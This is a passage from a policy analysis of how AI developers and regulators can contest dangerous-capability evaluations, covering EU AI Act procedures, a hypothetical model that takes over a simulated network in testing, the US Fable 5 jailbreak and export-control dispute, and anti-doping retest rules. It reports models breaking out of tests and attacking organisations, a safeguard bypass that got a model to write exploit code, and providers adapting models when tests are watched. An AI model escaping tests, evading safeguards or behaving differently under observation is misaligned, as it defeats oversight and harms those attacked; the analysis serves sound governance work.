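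The largest developers can't use this procedure for most of their models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the systemic-risk class currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class, and the six-month clause doesn't apply because it covers only designations under Article 52(4).

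A company often knows before training ends how much computing power it will use, so it may have to notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test. This makes it hard to use capability tests in the argument.

### When the Commission tests the model itself

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has gathered is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It normally has reason to request documents under Article 91 first, because they may make a test unnecessary.

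In September, the AI Office decides to test N4. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, contains the detailed rules. Under Article 2, the decision requesting access must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. The Commission can ask for as much access as Norvik's own employees have, including to the model's weights, if the evaluation requires it. Norvik must not impose technical limits that materially impede the test.

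The Commission can also make Norvik switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity. Uuk supports this because a provider that watched the test could adapt the model to it. Norvik may then have no record of its own if it later wants to dispute the result.

The Commission appoints an outside expert to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with a provider during at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare any interests. Norvik discovers that the expert worked for one of its competitors eight months ago and submits a reasoned objection.

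The objection must concern the expert's suitability, such as independence from AI companies, not the design of the test. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. That standard is demanding, and the Commission may have known about the contract when it appointed the expert. The regulation sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't suspend the test while the objection is pending.

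Uuk proposed a stricter rule that would automatically exclude any expert who had a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. It would apply only from August 2028, because there are currently too few qualified evaluators who haven't worked for the companies. Under the final regulation, the Commission decides how much weight to give past ties.

Norvik might have a different objection if the expert also belongs to the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint panel members directly, and Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't expressly prevent someone who voted for the alert about N4 from then testing N4. Norvik could reasonably prefer an expert who hadn't already expressed a suspicion, even though voting for the alert doesn't make someone dishonest.

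The expert tests the April checkpoint with 100 million tokens a run, and N4 takes over the simulated network in four of ten runs. Norvik's staff later learn, in a conversation with the AI Office, that a set-up script had left an administrator's password in an ordinary text file. N4 may have succeeded only because of this mistake, in which case the result could be a false alarm.

Neither Article 92 nor Regulation 2026/1755 gives Norvik an express right to a second evaluation. Norvik also has no express right at this stage to see the logs or comment on draft results. It can remove the password, rerun the test itself and send in the results. The AI Office may repeat its own test, but the rules don't require it to, even if Norvik identifies a specific fault.

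A provider could use a general right to retests to delay precautions, or keep asking for retests until chance produced a low score. These are good reasons to limit a provider to one retest on stated grounds, but they don't justify denying the right to a retest to a provider that can point to a leftover password.

### What can follow from a disputed evaluation

If the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", the Commission may ask Norvik under Article 93 to reduce that risk. It may also ask Norvik to restrict, withdraw or recall N4 where this is necessary and appropriate. The requirement that the concern be substantiated helps Norvik, because a concern that rests mainly on a faulty test is not well substantiated.

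The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with Norvik before requesting a measure. This is probably Norvik's best opportunity to explain the problem with the password, although the AI Office doesn't have to offer it. Norvik could also propose to add a filter for cyberattacks. The Commission could then make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. That would end the dispute without anyone deciding whether the test was sound.

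Norvik also has procedural rights outside fine proceedings. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows that the Act extends to model providers the rights that businesses have under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. These include the right to be told the grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, to comment before an authority takes it. Because these rights apply to measures, it isn't clear how far they would help a provider that wants to challenge an evaluation rather than a measure.

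The Commission can take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. Article 5 of Regulation 2026/1755 allows this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also find *prima facie* (at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act, so a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation isn't enough on its own.

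Uuk welcomes the power but calls it arbitrary that the Commission can use it only before proceedings open, since a serious risk could also emerge during a long investigation. The Commission kept this limit in the final text. For Norvik, the power already applies early, because the Commission could take N4 off the market before Norvik had a right to see the file.

### A hearing before a fine

If Norvik refuses to add the filter, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, which covers providers that intentionally or negligently fail to comply with a requested measure. The Commission can also fine providers for breaking the Act's rules on models, supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

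Having a dangerously capable model is not in itself an offence, so Norvik would object to the test as part of its defence, arguing that the Commission had no good reason to request the filter.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Norvik its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The hearing rights in Regulation 2026/1755 begin at this stage. Article 7 gives Norvik at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length, so Norvik could attach test results but perhaps not hundreds of millions of tokens of logs. Norvik can ask for more time before the deadline passes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

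The minimum period is short for a technical dispute, about a week shorter than the 20 business days in the evaluators' voluntary standard. If Norvik waits for the preliminary findings before commissioning its own test, it may not have the results in time.

Under Article 8, Norvik can also ask for access to the Commission's file, but only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. As a rule, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside Norvik may read the other documents on the file without redactions. This protects other companies' secrets, but the engineers who know N4 best might not see the details they need to find a fault.

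Even the outside experts can't see the Commission's internal documents. The regulation doesn't specify whether these include the raw logs of a test that the Commission ran. If the logs count as internal documents, Norvik's experts can't re-score the ten runs or check whether N4 ever opened the file with the password. The Commission may disclose internal documents when it needs to prove an infringement, so Norvik would have to argue that the findings depend on the logs and that it can't properly exercise its right to a hearing without them.

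If the Commission decides that it has no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. When they began with a downstream provider's complaint, it must first give the complainant a chance to comment. Closure isn't final, however. Article 6 lets the Commission reopen the proceedings, with these grounds given as examples:

- The measures it requested have proved ineffective, or the provider has broken a binding commitment.
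- The decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
- The model's systemic risks at EU level have changed significantly.

These grounds would cover many false clearances. For example, the Commission could reopen the case if it had closed it because Norvik's report falsely implied that the released checkpoint had been tested. But only the Commission can decide to reopen a case, and neither a complainant nor an independent researcher can require it to. The regulation has no equivalent clause for a provider that wants to reopen a finding against it.

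Article 10 gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continued, from the day it stopped. The five years start again if the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. Even with restarts, the limit is ten years, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. These time limits don't prevent the Commission from evaluating an older model.

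### What the EU courts can review

The EU courts can review all decisions the Commission takes under the AI Act. Under the general rules in the EU treaties, a company has two months to ask the courts to annul a decision addressed to it. Others usually have to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which would be difficult for the hospital association.

Norvik could challenge a fine, the designation of N4 or the decision requesting access. It probably couldn't challenge the expert's report alone, because the courts review acts with legal effects and treat most preparatory steps as part of the final decision. It would have to wait until the Commission relied on the report in a decision, and then argue that the error in the report made that decision unlawful.

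Article 101 gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. For other decisions, the judges review legality. On complex technical questions, the EU courts have traditionally looked for manifest errors rather than substituting their own assessment. A password that made the task much easier might count as a manifest error, but a disagreement about whether 100 million tokens was a realistic budget probably wouldn't.

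The court also can't produce a new capability result. If it annulled a decision because of the faulty test, the Commission would have to take account of the judgment and might then choose to test N4 again.

### When the Code of Practice requires another assessment

The procedures described so far deal mainly with decisions by the Commission. The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, gives more detail on a developer's duty to revisit its own conclusions. According to CSET, companies have a strong incentive to sign the Code because regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the Act. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su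 Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory has to update the report, after another full risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives these examples:

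- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities or behaviour have changed or will change materially, perhaps because of further training, new tools or more computing power during use.
- The way people use the model, or the systems they build it into, has changed materially or will do so.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
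- New developments have undermined the validity of the evaluations, materially improved testing methods or otherwise suggested that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

By signing the Code, Anthropic agreed to reassess its models after incidents or when elicitation improves. Its own policy has neither trigger. Incidents involving similar models also count, so the Hugging Face break-in could have required other signatories to reassess their own models. The list of triggers doesn't name a contrary result from an independent tester, but its last example would cover one that was credible enough.

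The signatory first judges whether one of these grounds exists. But "reasonable grounds" is a standard the AI Office can check against the evidence, so it is more useful in a dispute than a promise to reassess "as needed".

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers a report update, it must finish the assessment before offering the changed version to customers.

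A signatory can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so a full assessment doesn't always require repeating every evaluation. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training. If these tests, an incident or its monitoring of the released model reveals a problem, it has to assess the model more thoroughly.

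The Code gives outsiders some opportunities to find such problems. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released versions, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

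The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose Norvik's script missed takeovers in two of its ten original runs. Five random logs would have about a 22% chance of including neither of those runs and the same chance of including both. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with only ten runs, it should ask for all of them.

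Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release. This doesn't clearly require them to keep every raw log, so a later reviewer with a full account of a test could still be unable to re-score it.

### The appeal that certification decisions carry

The Act does provide for an appeal in its rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which concern particular uses of AI rather than the general capabilities of a model. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The notified body must give reasons,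 and an appeal procedure against its decisions must be available.

An older EU product directive already required member states to make this kind of appeal available, in its chapter *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies*. Article 44 leaves important details open, including who hears the appeal and whether anyone repeats the test.

If a company built a high-risk diagnostic tool on N4 and a notified body refused to certify it, the company could appeal, but Norvik has no such appeal against the Commission's evaluation of N4. One justification for this difference is that notified bodies are often private organisations, whereas the Commission is a public authority whose decisions the EU courts can review. But judges are poorly placed to decide whether a simulated network was realistic, so a technical review is still needed.

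### The record by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a designation under Article 52(4), a Commission evaluation under Article 92 or a reassessment. The AI Office has begun to request information, but sources differ on when it made its first formal requests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Mondaq article describes one set of requests about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

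In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission may open formal cases against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

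The first court case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The lack of a published evaluation is weak evidence that none has begun. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, so a designation should eventually become public. But Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't require the Commission to announce evaluations or publish their results. Uuk had asked for redacted summaries of the findings and a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation includes neither.

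## What recourse exists in the United States, and what did the Fable 5 dispute show?

In June 2026, the United States had no federal law for licensing or recalling AI models. When the government decided that Anthropic's newest public model was too risky to leave online, it used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods and technology to foreign buyers. The dispute ended after 18 days of negotiation, without a court ruling. The public still has mostly one side's account of the evidence.

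### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly took the findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed them with US officials.

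On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The UK's AISI, which was evaluating the models, also lost access (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The order interrupted independent testing when both sides needed more evidence.

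On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the government was relying on who the users were rather than on filters.

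Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. His letter stated that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

### What the government said

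The government's side comes mainly from officials' remarks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

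A source familiar with Anthropic gave *Fortune* a different account, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The source said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly true if officials asked for a fix shortly before the deadline.

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. At a congressional hearing in July, he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. It is unclear from his reported answers whether CAISI tested Fable before the order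 or only afterwards. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

### A complaint about safeguards and a reply about capability

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. But it had reviewed a written report that it believed was behind the order, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic therefore couldn't be sure that it was answering the government's whole case.

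Anthropic replied mainly with comparison tests. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic's own account is the only support for these results. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge, but the tests it cites as confirmation are Anthropic's.

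Amazon and Anthropic could both be right. Amazon found that Fable had done something its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic didn't deny this, but called the behaviour a borderline case within its "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. The comparison tests instead examined whether the outputs gave an attacker anything new.

Nobody disputed that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable, was dangerous. Anthropic says it can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was safe to release only if its safeguards kept users from accessing those abilities. The most important question was therefore whether the same bypass, or a slightly better one, could give users that access. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced officials that bypasses capable of this were imminent.

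Showing that weaker models can match the outputs Amazon obtained doesn't answer that concern. A more useful test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, and measure how often Fable completes them when a tester uses the reported bypass. Anthropic may have run a similar test, since it says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post gives no tasks, attempts or success rates. The post also omits how much help the weaker models received, which matters because a flaw is easier to find when a tester has already pointed to the right part of a program.

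### The new filter and the government's tests

Anthropic responded to the report by training a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would get through at least once about 63% of the time if the classifier blocked 99% of attempts, but only about 10% of the time if it blocked 99.9%. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Both figures cover only this technique, so they don't measure how well Fable resists new ones.

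Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. CyberScoop notes that some security professionals had already complained that Fable blocked routine defensive work.

When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration. If those tests are right, attackers can get most of what the filter blocks from Opus 4.8. The filter may still be worthwhile if it closes a route to Fable's stronger abilities, a possibility the comparison tests left open.

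Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this description to Anthropic. Lutnick confirmed only that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, that would weaken the case for the original order. A short statement from CAISI listing the versions it tested and the number of attempts would have been much better evidence than the developer's summary.

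Outside experts mostly criticised the procedure. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear, and he called the letter "standardless". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out that Commerce could have published the nature of the threat and the steps needed to remove it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

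Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company was fighting that decision in court. Amazon also had mixed interests, because it was both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. These possible conflicts of interest are a good reason to want someone else to test the bypass, though they don't show that it was harmless.

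### A scale for deciding what is urgent

The two sides also had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards) was. Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, which Anthropic calls an early draft, uses four criteria. The last column below is the author's own rough assessment of Amazon's finding against those criteria, not an official score.

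| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The technique takes attackers far beyond their existing tools, and helps even experts. | Zero or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison tests are right |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack. | Disputed; Anthropic calls it narrow |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill. | Too little public evidence to score |
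| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique. | Probably low at first, since Amazon reported it privately |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding stays at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if a narrow technique reveals a severe flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix.

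Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover it then would have scored high if no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to set priorities. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, shutting down one model does little good. With a shared scale, both sides would also have had to be specific. The government could have said whether it was worried about what Fable had already produced or about how far the technique might spread.

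But it makes the first criterion very powerful, because whoever compares the model with others can end the inquiry by finding no capability gain. The draft doesn't require that person to be independent or give the researcher who found the bypass a way to contest a score. The rule against lowering a level offers limited protection, because a developer that wants a low level can get one from the initial calculation.

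The scale also works better for demonstrated harms than for early warnings. Amazon's finding could score zero and still be the first sign of a more serious weakness. The draft lets assessors raise a score for that possibility but doesn't require it. And because the scale measures an ability against whatever else is available, several companies could each score a dangerous ability as a small gain by pointing to one another's models.

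All the named drafters of the scale are large technology companies, including Amazon, which was also the source of the Fable finding. Anthropic has invited comments from outsiders and says the government has given feedback. It promises to start work on mitigations immediately after confirming the most severe kind of bypass, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, but it hasn't published deadlines for the lower levels. Until someone independent can review a score, the scale mainly provides common terms for describing bypasses.

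### The legal basis of the order

The 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security says Commerce had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

The letter cited two powers, and lawyers have found problems with both. The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's publication site, this power applies to technology that officials have already identified through a process that must include a public comment period. A challenger could ask whether Fable had been through that process.

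The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using this rule to restrict every foreign person.

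It is also unclear whether using Fable online counts as an export at all. Someone who does so sends it text and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

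Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program too, yet the export rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

### An appeal to the bureau that enforces the order

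The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's administrative actions appeal to its Under Secretary. The list of excluded actions includes new regulations and civil penalties, but not "is informed" letters. Anthropic would have had 45 days from the date of the letter, until 27 July, to appeal. It could have submitted its comparison tests and asked for an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse.

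Kessler, the Under Secretary, defended the order before Congress, and his superior, Secretary Lutnick, had signed it. An appeal of this order would have worked more like a request for the department to reconsider. A company might also have had to argue about whether a letter signed by the Secretary counts as an action by BIS.

The Under Secretary must decide within a "reasonable time" and give written reasons. His decision is final, and the order stays in force until then unless he agrees to suspend it. The rules don't entitle an appellant to a new test by an independent expert, but they let the Under Secretary consult others and adopt additional procedures. He could therefore have asked CAISI to test the bypass on harder tasks and let Anthropic comment on the results.

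Published accounts of the dispute describe negotiations, not a formal appeal. Negotiating was probably faster for Anthropic, which got its models back before the deadline for an appeal had passed. But negotiations don't produce written reasons that other developers could use in later cases.

Part 756 is also of little use against a false clearance. If BIS takes no action against a model, there is nothing to appeal, so a hospital association that thought Norvik's N4 was too dangerous couldn't use Part 756 to demand a test.

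### What a court could have decided

People who think a federal agency has acted arbitrarily can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) largely removes that route for export controls. With two exceptions, it exempts the government's functions under the 2018 Act from the usual requirements for rulemaking, hearings and judicial review.

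A company can still argue that an order exceeds the powers Congress granted. Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for lawyers, made that argument in a lawsuit on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access to Anthropic's models. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws. Legion asked the court to annul the order and planned to seek a temporary halt to its enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit.

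Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge decided whether access to a model is an export, so the government could try to use the same power again.

Even a ruling for Legion might not have settled the technical dispute. A judge could have annulled the order by finding that online access is not an export, without considering how dangerous the bypass was. If the case had depended on classified evidence, Part 756 would have let the government show it to the judge in private, and Legion might have been unable to rebut it, however good its experts were.

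### The June order and the state laws

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the president signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Under the order, federal agencies must set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Neither S&P Global's nor Mayer Brown's description of the order mentions a procedure for contesting what the government's testers find.

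Participation is formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A developer that disputes a test result therefore takes a risk if it withdraws from testing.

Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to have its engineers work alongside the testers. This could help both sides catch a faulty test before a release, when the fault is easiest to correct. But it is still an informal arrangement between the government and one company, and outside researchers and customers have no say in it.

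State laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, broadly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. If Norvik published a summary implying that it had tested the April checkpoint, a critic could report the error to the attorney general. But the critic would have no right to a new test, and an honest but mistaken clearance might not break the law. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires disclosure and is enforced by the state.

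Laws on audits could go further, because developers or critics may want to dispute an audit's findings. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed having state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Reporting misconduct is a poor substitute for an appeal, because a careful and honest auditor can still be wrong.

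It remains unconfirmed whether the current texts of those two bills, or of Illinois's SB 315, let anyone contest an audit finding. The provisions to look for are a right to comment on a draft, review by someone other than the original auditor, and access to the logs behind the finding.

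## How do other fields retest and appeal technical findings?

The table compares the rules that sport, aviation, medicine and product certification already have for contesting a technical finding. Its last two rows cover international standards for testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025:2017) and for bodies that certify products (ISO/IEC 17065:2012).

| Procedure | Trigger | Who may ask | Who decides | Time limit | What happens meanwhile |
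| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-doping, second sample | A positive first analysis | The athlete or the anti-doping organisation | The laboratory reports the result; a hearing panel rules on any violation | A deadline in the notice to the athlete | The organisation may suspend the athlete, and sometimes must |
| Air accidents, international rules | New and significant evidence | Nobody has a formal right to ask | The state that investigated | None | The report stands |
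| Air accidents, United States | New evidence or a demonstrated error | A party to the investigation or someone with a direct interest | The board that made the finding | None for filing; 90 days for other parties' comments | The report stands |
| Medicines, United States | A regulatory action disputed on scientific or medical grounds | The company that applied | The next level of management | A target of 30 days for a response | The action stays in force |
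| Testing laboratories | A complaint about the laboratory's work or results | Anyone | Someone who didn't do the work | None | The laboratory may have to stop work or withhold reports if it finds a fault |
| Certifiers | A complaint, or an appeal against a decision | Anyone can complain; the client can appeal | Someone who took no part in the certification | None | The decision normally stands |

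In most of these procedures, the original finding stays in effect during the challenge. If AI evaluation copied that rule, a developer contesting a false alarm would have to keep its extra safeguards until the dispute ended, which is the cautious choice. But a wrongly cleared model would also stay on the market while someone contested the clearance.

### The second sample in anti-doping

Athletes' urine or blood goes into two sealed containers, A and B, at collection. Sport Integrity Australia explains that the laboratory analyses A first, knowing only the kit number. If it finds a banned substance, the anti-doping organisation checks whether the athlete had a medical exemption and whether everyone followed the procedures. According to *Adverse Analytical Finding (AAF)*, a guide for athletes, the organisation then informs the athlete of the right to have B analysed and to attend the analysis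 or send a representative.

Under World Rugby's anti-doping rules, a player can accept the A sample result and waive analysis of the B sample, but the federation can have the B sample analysed anyway. A suspension can start before that analysis. New Zealand's 2027 rules, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 7*, make some provisional suspensions mandatory and leave others to the Commission's discretion. If the country's Sports Tribunal upholds or lifts a mandatory suspension, the losing side can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

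If the B sample confirms the A sample's result, the case goes to a hearing. If it doesn't, the whole test counts as negative, and any suspension based on it ends. World Rugby can still use other evidence to pursue the player under a separate rule against using banned substances.

This rule would be dangerous in a capability evaluation. When a laboratory finds a steroid in sample A and none in sample B, one of the analyses is probably wrong, because both samples contain the same urine. But if Norvik's N4 takes over the simulated network twice in its first ten runs and once in the next ten, both counts can be correct, and the second set of runs doesn't cancel the first two takeovers.

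Requiring confirmation also changes how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose a model that succeeds in 30% of runs is dangerous and one that succeeds in 5% is not. Under Norvik's rule, a model is above the threshold after two takeovers in ten runs.

| Decision rule | Chance of clearing the dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm about the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One set of ten runs | 15% | 9% |
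| Two sets, and both must reach two takeovers | 28% | 0.7% |
| Two sets, and either is enough | 2% | 16% |

Sports bodies have good reason to prefer the second rule, since a false positive can end an innocent person's career. A missed capability could harm far more people than a missed cheat, so evaluators should consider which error is worse before copying that preference. They could also pool all twenty runs and set a threshold for the total, which uses more of the evidence than two separate verdicts.

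The anti-doping rules on procedural faults are easier to adapt. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management* provides that departures from the standard don't invalidate a result, except in cases set out in the World Anti-Doping Code. Broadly, the exceptions cover departures that could reasonably have caused the finding. If the athlete shows that a departure could reasonably have done so, the anti-doping organisation has to prove that it didn't.

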